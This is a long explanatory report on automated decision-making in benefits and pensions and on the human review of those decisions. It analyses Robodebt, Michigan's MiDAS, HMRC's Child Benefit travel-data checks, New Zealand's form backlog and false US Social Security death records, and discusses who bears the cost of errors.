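# Human review of automated decisions on benefits, pensions and public services

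## How benefit decisions are automated and where a person can stand in them

In benefits, an automated decision is a decision on a person's entitlement, payment or debt that software produces in whole or in part. Governments have made such decisions for decades, mostly with ordinary programs that apply a benefit's rules to data the state already holds. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands a computer decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014 and decides about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution, lists more than two dozen kinds of decision that it makes without human input, from awarding the maternity grant to refusing social assistance when an applicant has sent no bank statements.

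Human review means that an official looks at an automated decision and can change it, either before it takes effect or after the person affected complains. How much protection this gives depends first on when the official reviews the decision.

### The steps of a claim

Vera is an invented claimant, a 67-year-old bus driver who stops work and applies for an old-age pension with a means-tested supplement towards her rent. Her agency is also invented, but real agencies have automated most of the steps she goes through.

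Vera begins with an application on the agency's website. The software fills in her name and date of birth from the population register, and the form accepts only answers that fit its fields. For Dutch child benefit, the process starts before the parents apply. When a municipality registers a birth, the data pass to the Social Insurance Bank, where a computer prepares an application that the parents only have to check. At the application step, an official could take Vera's claim by telephone or record something the form has no box for, such as an employer who never reported her wages.

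The next step is data matching, which compares records from different bodies to find discrepancies or changes of circumstance. The software checks Vera's answers against tax records and her employer's wage reports. An official who saw a mismatch could phone the employer or accept a payslip instead of the database record. Zouridis and colleagues found that the two Dutch systems they studied mostly accepted other bodies' data without checking its content and relied on citizens to report mistakes.

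Varma, a Finnish insurer that administers statutory earnings-related pensions, has automated the eligibility test for plain old-age pensions since 2017. Varma's *Adoption Decision* names two variables: whether the applicant has reached the earliest pension age for her year of birth, and whether she has left the job from which she is retiring. Varma defines in advance which situations need judgement and sends those to an official. With partial pensions, the official handling the matter can also block the automation. Finnish old-age pension applications took 4 days on average to process in 2025 and disability pension applications took 39, according to the Finnish Centre for Pensions' *Total processing time of earnings-related pension applications by pension benefit*. The need for judgement and the wait for medical evidence probably each explain some of that gap.

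The program calculates the amount by applying a formula to Vera's earnings record. It uses the record as it stands, whereas an official could notice that four years are missing and ask for her old contracts. She is then paid every month, and the software adjusts the sum when the law changes the rate or when she passes a threshold. Dutch child benefit changes in this way when a child turns 6 or 12, and parents see the underlying decision only if they ask for it. If a monthly payment run failed, an official could make a payment by hand.

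Vera's supplement depends on her means, so she will face periodic checks. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Targeted Case Reviews of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and gives people 14 days to send evidence. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów* reported that the DWP plans similar checks between 2026 and 2029 on Pension Credit, which tops up the income of poor pensioners. Software can pick Vera's file, send the letter and count the days, but an official could telephone and learn that she is in hospital.

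If a recipient does not answer, the software can suspend the payment while the agency checks her entitlement. Kela's automation goes further for certain benefits and cancels them when the recipient does not answer a request for information. It also cancels benefits based on a register entry, such as a record of a death. An official could read the file before a payment stops, or restore the payment afterwards.

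Debt recovery can also be automated. If a later data match shows income that Vera did not declare, the software recalculates her benefit for the past months and proposes a debt equal to the amount overpaid. Kela automates such proposals for students who earn more than the annual limit, and its proposed decisions on student aid become final unless the recipient requests a review. An official could check whether the income was Vera's and fell in those months, and could waive the debt or spread the repayments where the law allows.

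Her last step is to appeal, or first to seek an internal review, in which the agency that made the decision reconsiders it. Software may log the appeal and draft the letters. At Ilmarinen, another Finnish pension insurer, a person examines every appeal that an entrepreneur brings against its automated decisions on insured income, and appealing is free, according to Ilmarinen's *Automated decision-making*. If a claim looks routine, the official who handles the review or appeal may be the first person to read the file. The agency could have involved a person at every earlier step, but may not have done so at any of them.

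### Rules, risk models and decision support

Most of Vera's claim was handled by fixed rules written in code, such as granting the pension if the applicant has reached the required age and left the job. The same facts always produce the same answer, and a lawyer can in principle check the code against the statute, though this can be hard in practice. Zouridis and colleagues report that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in the two Dutch systems, because programmers had been adding to old software for years.

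The developers of a statistical risk model instead take past cases with known results, use statistics to find which features went together with error or fraud, and score new cases on that pattern. The score is an estimate about people whose records resemble Vera's, so it can be accurate for them as a group and still be wrong about her. IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* that the DWP is testing a machine-learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, and that it insists its staff will always decide the cases. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a British research group, found that only 21% of reviews turn up a payment error, though this figure doesn't measure the new model's accuracy. Kela uses no machine learning or statistical modelling to make its automated decisions.

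In decision support, software recommends or ranks, and an official formally takes the decision. The term concerns who decides, so the software can use either fixed rules or a risk model. Varma uses fixed rules to make decisions, while the DWP uses a model to advise officials. An agency that stopped payments to everyone above a certain risk score would be using a model to make decisions. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), considers automated systems inadequate for decisions that must weigh ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences as well as likelihoods, and gives justice as its example. Deciding on a plea of hardship in a benefit case seems to require the same kind of judgement.

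### In, on and over the loop

Designers describe an official as being in, on or over the loop. A person in the loop must act on Vera's case before the decision takes effect, so no suspension goes out until an official approves it. A person on the loop supervises a running system and steps in when something looks wrong, such as when a thousand suspensions go out in a morning instead of the usual fifty. A person over the loop sets the terms on which the system runs at all. Serco's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Systems*, a company glossary, uses these three terms, while the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), has "human in command" as its third term. Varma's management team for pension services acted over the loop in August 2024, when it formally confirmed the automated procedures that the company was already running.

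Of these people, only the one in the loop routinely reads Vera's file. Someone watching the whole system may catch a fault that affects a thousand pensioners but miss one that affects only her. The European Data Protection Supervisor's May checklist, EDPS (2026), bases the choice on risk. It calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts that lighter arrangements may be enough elsewhere.

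People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely, however. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, applies it to any design that builds in human oversight at strategic points, which would cover all three positions. An agency can therefore claim a human in the loop even when nobody has looked at the individual case. It may also have a reason to make that claim, because European and UK law attach special rights to "solely automated" decisions.

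### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how officials came to leave these places, using Dutch student grants as one of its two cases. It starts from the street-level bureaucrat, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over what they get. Discretion here means a choice or judgement that the law leaves to the decision-maker. The grant officials had a great deal of it. They knew their students, sometimes rang to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

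The student grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so officials lost room for judgement first at the end of the process and then in the earlier steps. By the early 1980s they could accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the grant officials. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Students could reach a human decision-maker only by lodging a formal objection.

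From about 1996 the form processors began to disappear as well, because applicants typed in their own data and the agency's systems drew on tax and municipal records. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles ordinary cases individually. System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts have replaced caseworkers in deciding what citizens receive. They choose definitions, make vague terms precise and link registers. In doing so they interpret the law, and they can get it wrong. An administrative court, for example, rejected the way the student-finance software handled travel expenses. In Vera's case, a programmer might have had to decide whether a driver who keeps one school run a week has "left the job". That decision would bind everyone in her position, and no official would consider her case individually.

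Bovens and Zouridis grant that software applies the law far more evenly than officials did. For example, whether an applicant arrives by car does not affect the result. But they worry that automated decisions are rigid, because a fact that matters to fairness cannot be taken into account if no designer foresaw it. They limit their account to large agencies that process routine cases, and they think laws written as if-then rules are best suited to automation.

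Zouridis and colleagues discuss later research by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that officials in system-level agencies kept some freedom of interpretation but that the technology concealed it. They add that people still decide some cases, but increasingly only those that the software rejects or flags. The software's designers therefore influence which files a human reviewer sees.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

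At whatever stage officials review a decision, they can correct a wrong result only if they can interpret the output, assess it against the person's facts, and intervene to change the payment. Interpreting the output means knowing, for example, that a code on the screen stands for an unanswered letter, or that a score is an estimate, not a finding of fraud. Assessing it takes access to the file, knowledge of the benefit and sometimes a telephone call. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a brief from a research project in eight European countries, warns that many caseworkers are losing their knowledge of benefits as automated systems are introduced. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper on human oversight discusses similar requirements. According to a law firm's summary, Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems*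 (2025), operators need the information to understand and evaluate a decision and the authority to override it without fear of reprisal.

An official can understand a result, know it is unfair and still be unable to change it. Bovens and Zouridis give the example of a Dutch speeding fine that a computer issues from a camera's record. The driver appeals and proves that a traffic sign was missing. A public prosecutor can see that the driver is right, and under the older system could have reduced the fine. Under the 2002 system, the law no longer permitted a reduction, and the agency had no procedure for one.

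The obstacle may also be the software. Zouridis and colleagues found that staff using the Dutch benefit and tax systems could not delete the code for a decision the agency had since retracted. They could only add a note that it was wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cautions against scapegoating the human in such set-ups, because the failures often come from design choices outside that person's control.

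### Why benefits are a special case

Benefits pay for food and rent, so mistakes in benefit decisions can be serious. *When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong, an Apology Is Not Enough* (Hickey, 2026) describes how wrongly suspended payments in New Zealand can leave someone who lives from one payment to the next with an empty fridge, unpaid rent, no heating or missed medication. Back-payment arrives after the rent was due. Automation was not the only cause of the errors. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the Public Service Association, the union for public servants, blamed a hurried change in the law and a workforce too small to clear the paperwork. It expected more automation with less oversight to make errors larger. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but the government has acknowledged the failures and apologised.

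Vera can't take her claim to a competitor either. The DWP handles about 2.5 million payments every working day. When it took some services offline after suspicious activity on its systems, it said that people already on pensions and regular benefits would still be paid. New claimants and people reporting a change of income could do almost nothing online, and the department moved 1,400 more staff to the telephones, according to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři s pomocí AI ochromili britské úřady*.

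A statutory pension is also a legal right, so anyone who meets the conditions is owed the money. Varma describes its final decision as legal confirmation of that right, which the applicant can appeal. The Dutch education ministry, by contrast, once regarded a student grant as more of a favour, which is partly why its officials had so much discretion. An agency whose software wrongly refuses Vera withholds what the law already entitles her to, whereas a bank that turns away a sound borrower has usually broken no promise.

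Courts can strike down a whole automated system as well as a single decision. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, and the case was still pending at the Supreme Court of Appeal when legal scholar Mark Gaffley described it in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026).

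## How payments are stopped and debts raised before anyone has looked

A data match shows only that two records disagree. If tax records show that a claimant earned £9,000 last year and benefit records show £4,000, the claimant may have hidden a job. But an employer may have reported late, the wages may belong to someone with the same name, or the two agencies may count different months. Someone has to find out why the records differ. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS system and the Child Benefit checks of HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) in Britain, the agency acted on the mismatch first and left the person affected to find the cause. In New Zealand in 2026, a ministry stopped people's payments for not handing in a form that they had in fact handed in.

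The sequence was much the same in all four places. The agency treated a discrepancy, or a gap in its own records, as a finding against the person. They had to disprove it by a deadline, often with documents that the agency could have obtained more easily. If they missed the letter, or their reply was still in a queue when the deadline passed, the payment stopped or the debt stood without any official having to conclude that they had been overpaid.

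Agencies need deadlines because some people who have lost their entitlement will never reply, and unless payments stop by default, they could run for years. The four cases raise the questions of how much an official should check before the deadline period starts, and who should go without the money during that period.

### Robodebt and income averaging

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services piloted in 2015 and launched nationally in 2016. The department ran Centrelink, the agency that pays most Australian benefits. The scheme's software compared the income people had reported to Centrelink with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, and flagged people who seemed to have declared too little.

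An Australian working-age benefit depends on what the person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office usually held one total for the year. The department used income averaging, dividing the total by the number of fortnights and assuming that the person had earned that amount in each one.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights of work, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit. She truthfully tells Centrelink that she is earning nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. On the averaged figure, she should have received 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 less each fortnight. Over her 13 fortnights on benefit, that adds up to a debt of A$5,525 that she does not owe.

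People tend to claim unemployment benefit because their earnings have stopped, and for them averaging counts wages from before the claim as income during it. The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same wage all year, and it can even favour the claimant. A person on benefit who earns A$300 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose A$75 under the same rule, but her average is A$150, so the software would find nothing to recover.

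Centrelink had matched its records against tax data long before 2016, and had sometimes resorted to averages. The scheme removed most of the compliance officer's role. Previously, an officer looked at each mismatch and could use the agency's legal powers to get payslips from the employer before raising a debt. In the example, payslips would have shown that the wages ended after the thirteenth fortnight. The work was slow, and the agency handled about 20,000 cases a year.

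Under the new scheme, the software sent people a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the software applied the average and raised a debt. At the scheme's peak, the department was starting about 20,000 cases a week. A 2017 investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the early letters did not include the department's helpline number.

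In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that a debt the department had raised against Deanna Amato was invalid. The Commonwealth agreed to the order, which recorded that averaged tax data alone could not establish that she owed the money. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action. He found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund what it had collected and paid another A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

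A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts calculated this way might not comply with the legislation. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

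The debts would still have been unlawful if officers had merely approved the averaged figures. The older check protected people because the officer could get better evidence.

### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

In Michigan, the software made findings about people's honesty as well as their earnings. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), if a person earned wages and drew benefit in the same quarter, MiDAS could spread the wages evenly over the weeks of that quarter. This is income averaging over a shorter period, and it produces the same error for someone who worked in January and claimed in March.

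MiDAS then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using once she found a job. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. The software recorded a finding of fraud if she did not answer within 10 days or if she gave certain answers. The penalty could reach four times the overpayment, and the agency could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

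Fraud ordinarily requires intent. An unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of intent, because the system records the same thing whether the claimant ignored the message or never saw it. Even when a claimant answered, the software could only register which box she had ticked. An official might have telephoned her and learned that she had misread a question about gross and net pay.

People often cite an error rate of 93% for MiDAS. The figure comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 cases in which the software had found fraud with no human involvement. The agency reversed the fraud finding in 20,965 of them, or 93%. Some of those claimants may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, and the figure doesn't cover the system's other decisions.

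A larger review, completed by the agency in 2017, included cases in which staff had played some part. The agency reversed 85% of about 40,000 fully automated fraud findings and 44% of about 22,600 findings with some human involvement. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the staff. Still, the 44% reversal rate suggests that many staff contributed little.

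The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state settled the case for US$20 million that October.

### Flight records and Child Benefit

HMRC, the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so payments continue if the family emigrates and doesn't report it. In 2021 HMRC realised that it might find such families using travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The fullest account of what followed is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

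The Home Office told HMRC from the start that its data could not establish where a person lived. The data came mainly from details that carriers send before departure, so someone who cancelled a trip could still appear to have left. The Home Office could not check this against border records because Britain doesn't collect them for people leaving. HMRC also used only flight data at first, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry could seem never to have returned.

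#### The pilot and the dropped check

The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Experienced compliance staff then looked for these people in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. The staff dropped the case, without telling the claimant, if he or she appeared to have a continuing job in Britain. This check removed 527 people, and other checks removed 79.

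For the remaining 3,656 claimants, HMRC stopped the payment at once and wrote to ask for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took this higher rate as support for suspending payments first. But the results also mean that it stopped payments to 1,411 claimants who were entitled to them, even with experienced staff and the PAYE check in place.

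HMRC had planned to use its tax credits staff, who knew how to run compliance checks, for the larger exercise. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading a PAYE record takes some judgement. For instance, an occupational pension can look like a wage, and a company director may draw a salary from a British firm while living in Spain. HMRC considered the PAYE check too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after the payment had stopped.

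Operational staff, analysts and policy staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC's internal auditors later found that the scheme had no single senior owner and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change. Officials had earlier called the risk that the data would wrongly flag families as emigrants "remote" and "tolerable", according to internal documents reported in The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. In the pilot, 46% of the matches HMRC investigated turned out to be eligible claimants or people whom the PAYE check cleared.

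Two other changes made things worse. For people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, HMRC replaced its letter with an untested 14-page form containing 73 questions. It believes most of the claimants received the form. The Home Office data also went back five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period increased the chance of picking out a parent for an absence that ended before her child was born.

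Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned through the Republic, across a land border that the flight data did not cover.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making. Staff suspended each payment manually, using guidance, and interpreted any evidence before deciding whether a person was eligible. But when they suspended a payment, they no longer checked the wage record, which HMRC already held and which could have shown that the match was wrong. Their involvement therefore gave claimants little protection at that point.

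Calls from claimants rose through October. HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of the month, apologised, and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. It also brought back a simplified PAYE check and trained the new staff to carry it out. The staff learned the check in a few weeks during the crisis, so HMRC could presumably have trained them in August.

#### How many eligible families lost their payments

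The published answers range from "over 8000" to 17,048. The lower figure appears in a National Audit Office press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. It seems to be rounded from the full investigation's count of 8,829 people whom HMRC had confirmed as eligible through its enquiries by April 2026. That count leaves out another 5,327 people whose payments HMRC had also stopped, and whom it cleared through the late PAYE check. Together they make 14,156 people, or 59% of everyone HMRC suspended.

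The higher figure comes from HMRC. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, said payments had resumed for 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants by the end of December, as Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported in January. HMRC withdrew that figure two months later. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises HMRC's letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, explains that the earlier data wrongly included cases that staff had assessed beforehand and never opened.

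In a further letter in September, Marks (2026) put the number of people confirmed as eligible by December at 12,800, about 4,200 lower than the January figure. *Child Benefit*, a minister's answer to Parliament (Tomlinson, 2025), had given 14,994 for the end of November, but the revised table gives 10,800. The difference is again about 4,200, so one batch of unopened cases probably inflated both earlier figures.

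By 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 people as eligible and found about 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. The 14,400 figure is the best available count of eligible families whose payments HMRC stopped. It may be slightly too high, because HMRC used a simplified PAYE check that was less thorough than the one in the pilot and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. Of the 826 people HMRC investigated in Northern Ireland, 744 were eligible.

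It is harder to tell how many of these suspensions HMRC would have avoided by keeping the PAYE check at the start. The 5,327 people it later cleared this way are probably a minimum, since others with British jobs had already sent in their own evidence. In a second ministerial answer, *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2026) conceded that HMRC could not completely separate the two groups. The check would not have helped eligible parents who had no job or were self-employed, since PAYE doesn't cover self-employment.

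The figure of 9,300 also needs careful reading, because HMRC ended the claims of people who did not respond. HMRC had found only 8% of the cases it closed by December to be ineligible. By February, after it had closed thousands of slower cases, the share was 41%. Many of the slower cases probably involved people who had never answered, but Marks does not give a separate figure for them. Families that have emigrated are likely to miss the letter, but so are families that have moved across town. HMRC's internal reviews had overturned about 300 findings of ineligibility by the end of April.

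#### HMRC's case for the scheme

HMRC estimates that it loses £270 million a year to fraud and error in Child Benefit, about 2% of its spending on the benefit. Unreported moves abroad are among the main causes, and HMRC's older methods missed people who didn't tell any part of HMRC they were leaving. HMRC expected its enquiries to reach fewer than 1% of recipients, and thought those who were eligible would face only a small amount of extra administration. It backdated payments to those it confirmed as eligible. Asking all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their eligibility periodically would burden far more people.

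HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, and it concluded that about 9,300 people were receiving money they had no right to. The National Audit Office accepts that the data are useful and wants HMRC to keep trying new methods. It blames the problems on how HMRC ran the rollout.

This defence justifies using the data better than it justifies stopping the money first. While the suspensions were still in force, HMRC said it was confident that the majority were correct, according to Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks*, but it was wrong. The Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, supported innovative ways of fighting fraud but said HMRC appeared to have been "cavalier with people's finances", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*.

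The savings have fallen short of the plan too. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years, and based on the pilot it forecast a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. In June it still expected to achieve the longer-term savings, but by September Marks expected them to be lower than the roughly £350 million in the government's 2024 budget.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with several changes:

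- Staff check PAYE before contacting anyone, and the Home Office data now include ferries and Channel Tunnel trains.
- Claimants have a month to respond before HMRC suspends anything. If they don't, it suspends the payment and allows another month before deciding.
- HMRC asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and since April people have been able to send it online.
- People in Northern Ireland whose journey was to the Republic are no longer included.

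HMRC at first opened no more than 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how each one was handled. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 cases and closed about 650. In almost half of the closed cases the claimant was ineligible, which is better than the 39% in the first rollout. The final share could be higher still, because eligible people's cases tended to close first in that rollout.

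### New Zealand's unprocessed forms

Claimants in the HMRC scheme could get their payments back by answering, but in New Zealand some people lost money even though they had answered before the deadline. A 2025 law change required many people on benefits to confirm their circumstances every year. The Ministry of Social Development then received more forms than it could process in time, and payments stopped if the form was still unprocessed at the deadline.

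The Otago Daily Times reported the case of Tom Evison, an 84-year-old pensioner with a deadline of 28 July. He took his documents to the local service centre on 21 July. The ministry automatically sends a reminder a week before a deadline, so his letter was dated the same day. It arrived four days later and warned that two of his payments would stop. On 28 July the ministry stopped his Disability Allowance because it had not yet processed his form. His fortnightly income fell by about NZ$200, which he said was a week's groceries.

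Evison also lost his Winter Energy Payment, for a different reason. The government had meant to exempt that payment from the annual check but left the exemption out of the legislation, so thousands of pensioners missed payments they should have received. The ministry apologised to Evison, confirmed that he had filed on time, and paid him the missing money the following week.

The ministry stopped his allowance even though he had met the deadline and its staff had his documents. As the ministry ran it, the system counted a form as received only when someone had processed it, so it could not distinguish him from someone who had sent nothing.

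None of this required sophisticated software, and the Public Service Association says people processed the law change. A deadline with an automatic consequence is enough to cause the harm if there are too few officials to read the replies. An agency that promises human review therefore also has to say what happens to the payment until a reviewer looks at the case.

### Who pays while the case waits

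An agency that doubts someone's entitlement can either stop the payment or keep paying while it checks. Some legal systems limit this choice by requiring a hearing before certain benefits stop. Where the law allows either option, the agency decides who bears the cost of its mistakes.

If the agency stops payments before checking, people who turn out to be entitled go without the money until the check is finished, and back-payment comes too late for the bills that fell due in the meantime. HMRC offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200, about £63 each. HMRC takes the small total and the low number of complaints as a sign that the harm was limited, but the total may also be small because few people claim compensation when they have to prove their loss to the office that caused it.

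Stopping payments before reviewing a case also gives the agency less reason to hurry, because the claimant bears almost all the cost of each week's delay. HMRC tracked how many claims it ended and how much it saved, but it could not tell the National Audit Office the average time eligible families had waited for their payments to resume.

If the agency keeps paying while it checks a claim, the public pays for any benefits that go to people who turn out not to be entitled. The agency can try to recover the money, but this is hard when the person has left the country or already spent it. Claimants can also lose out. Someone who misunderstood the rules builds up a debt for as long as the check lasts, and might have preferred the payments to stop early.

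If HMRC had paid everyone in its first Child Benefit rollout for one more month before suspending anyone, the roughly 9,300 ineligible claimants would have received about £1.6 million, on a rough calculation. That is less than 3% of the £60 million that HMRC says the rollout saved. Suspending the 14,400 eligible families for a month withheld about £2.5 million that they were owed. Both estimates use the 2026–27 rates of £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child, and assume that the families drew the full benefit and had the average of about 1.7 children, which gives about £171 a month per family. The £1.6 million estimate would have to be many times too low before an extra month of payments threatened the savings.

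Stopping payments before checking is easier to defend when nearly all the matches are right and the money would be hard to recover. A record of a recipient's death usually meets both conditions, although a false one leaves a living pensioner without payments. HMRC's travel data was far less accurate than the first condition requires. Even in the pilot, after checks by experienced staff, almost four in ten of the people whose benefit was suspended were entitled to it.

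Under the redesigned scheme, HMRC keeps paying for a month and then suspends payments to those who have not replied, so people who answer promptly should lose nothing. But a parent who does not reply because she has changed address can still lose the benefit, even though no official has found that she left the country. A telephone call or text before the suspension would help some of these parents, and HMRC did use follow-up calls and texts while case numbers were low. New Zealand's ministry could have protected Evison with a simpler rule that counts a form as received on the day a person hands it in.

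The case for acting before checking is weakest when the agency is collecting an old debt. HMRC could at least argue that it was losing money every week it waited. In Robodebt and many of the MiDAS cases, the state had paid the benefit months or years earlier, so waiting for an officer to obtain the payslips would only have delayed repayment.

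## How people are caught between departments and their computers

An official may have the power to restart a payment but not to keep it running. If the mistake that stopped the payment is in another body's database, the next automatic update can stop it again.

A source register is a database whose entries other agencies copy and treat as true, such as a register of deaths. The Dutch government uses its registers to award allowances, detect fraud and levy taxes, and it shares the data so that people have to provide them only once. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in *Citizens and businesses not yet at centre of basic registers* (2019) that when an entry is wrong, people struggle to learn where and when the error arose. Without help from an authority that understands the whole system, they find it nearly impossible to correct the error and reverse its consequences.

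### How one wrong entry stops a pension twice

Suppose Vera, the retired bus driver, is drawing her pension when a man in the same town dies. The registrar who records his death swaps two digits of his identity number and enters Vera's by mistake. That night the death register sends its new entries to every organisation that subscribes. The pension agency's software finds Vera's number, changes her status to "deceased" and stops her pension. Her health insurer's software cancels her cover, and her bank freezes her account.

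Vera takes her passport to the pension office. The clerk sees that she is alive, overrides her status and restarts her pension, but he cannot edit the death register. Every Sunday the agency's software compares all its records with the full register to catch any deaths that the nightly updates missed. It finds Vera listed as alive in one database and dead in the other. The software's designers decided that the register should prevail in a conflict, so the software stops her pension again.

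| Day | Event | Death register | Pension system | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Registrar enters Vera's number by mistake | Dead | Alive | In payment |
| Tuesday | Nightly update arrives | Dead | Dead | Stopped |
| Thursday | Clerk sees her passport and overrides the status | Dead | Alive | Restarted |
| Sunday | Software compares all records with the register | Dead | Dead | Stopped |

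Both officials may be doing their jobs properly. The clerk who decides payments has no authority over the register. The registrar can correct the entry but has no authority over pensions, and may not know who has copied the entry. If Vera complains, each can truthfully tell her that part of her problem is the other's responsibility.

A delay can hide the problem. If the agency skipped the Sunday comparison and processed only new entries, the clerk's override might last for months, until a change to Vera's entry made the register send it out again. By then the clerk would have closed the case, and a different official might not know that the same problem had happened before.

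Correcting the register may not be enough either. Every subscriber's software can process a new death report, but it may not be designed to handle the withdrawal of one. A program that no longer checks closed files will miss the correction. Subscribers can also pass the error on to others. If the bank hears of Vera's death from both the register and her insurer, it has two matching records that come from the same typing mistake.

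The clerk could set the software to ignore the register in Vera's case. That would protect her pension now, but payments might continue long after she really died. A temporary flag would be safer. When the databases conflicted, the software would alert an official and keep paying until the official had reviewed her case. The agency would need enough staff to read the alerts.

### False death records in US Social Security

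The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits in the United States. It records deaths in the Numident, its master database of Social Security numbers, and uses this to produce the Death Master File, which it shares with other bodies. The SSA's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, identified 24,219 people on benefits who had at least one false death record between January 2020 and December 2024 (*Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased*, 2026).

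In 2025 the SSA posted 5.6 million deaths to the Numident and later found that 12,504 of them (0.22%) were wrong. That is about 34 people a day. The 2025 count seems to cover everyone with a Social Security number, but the five-year total covers only people on benefits, so comparing the two would not show whether the problem is growing.

The error rate can also mislead without the number of errors. Kiplinger's *What Happens When Social Security Thinks You're Dead?*, a personal finance article, gives older figures of errors in about a third of 1% of 2.9 million death records a year, and 7,000 to 12,000 people affected. The rate for 2025 is lower, but the SSA posted almost twice as many deaths that year, and the number of errors was slightly above the older range. Both sets leave out any errors the SSA has not yet accepted.

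#### Where the errors start and how they spread

According to the auditors, false entries start either when an SSA technician types the wrong number while recording a real death or when the SSA receives a false report. That report could come from a relative, another government agency, a bank, or a representative payee, who manages benefits on another person's behalf. A person may well have made the first mistake in either case, but the auditors do not say how many errors began each way or how many came from another organization's software.

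Software then helps to spread the mistake. States now send most death reports, and a program called the Death Information Processing System checks them against the SSA's records and posts those that pass to the Numident, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Rejection of State Death Reports* (2025). This check can presumably catch a number that does not match the name, but not a false report with all the right details. Reports from families and funeral homes used to get even less scrutiny. A 2008 audit quoted in 401(k) Specialist's *SSA Pushes Back on Claims of Widespread Death Record Fraud* found that the SSA considered them already verified and posted them immediately.

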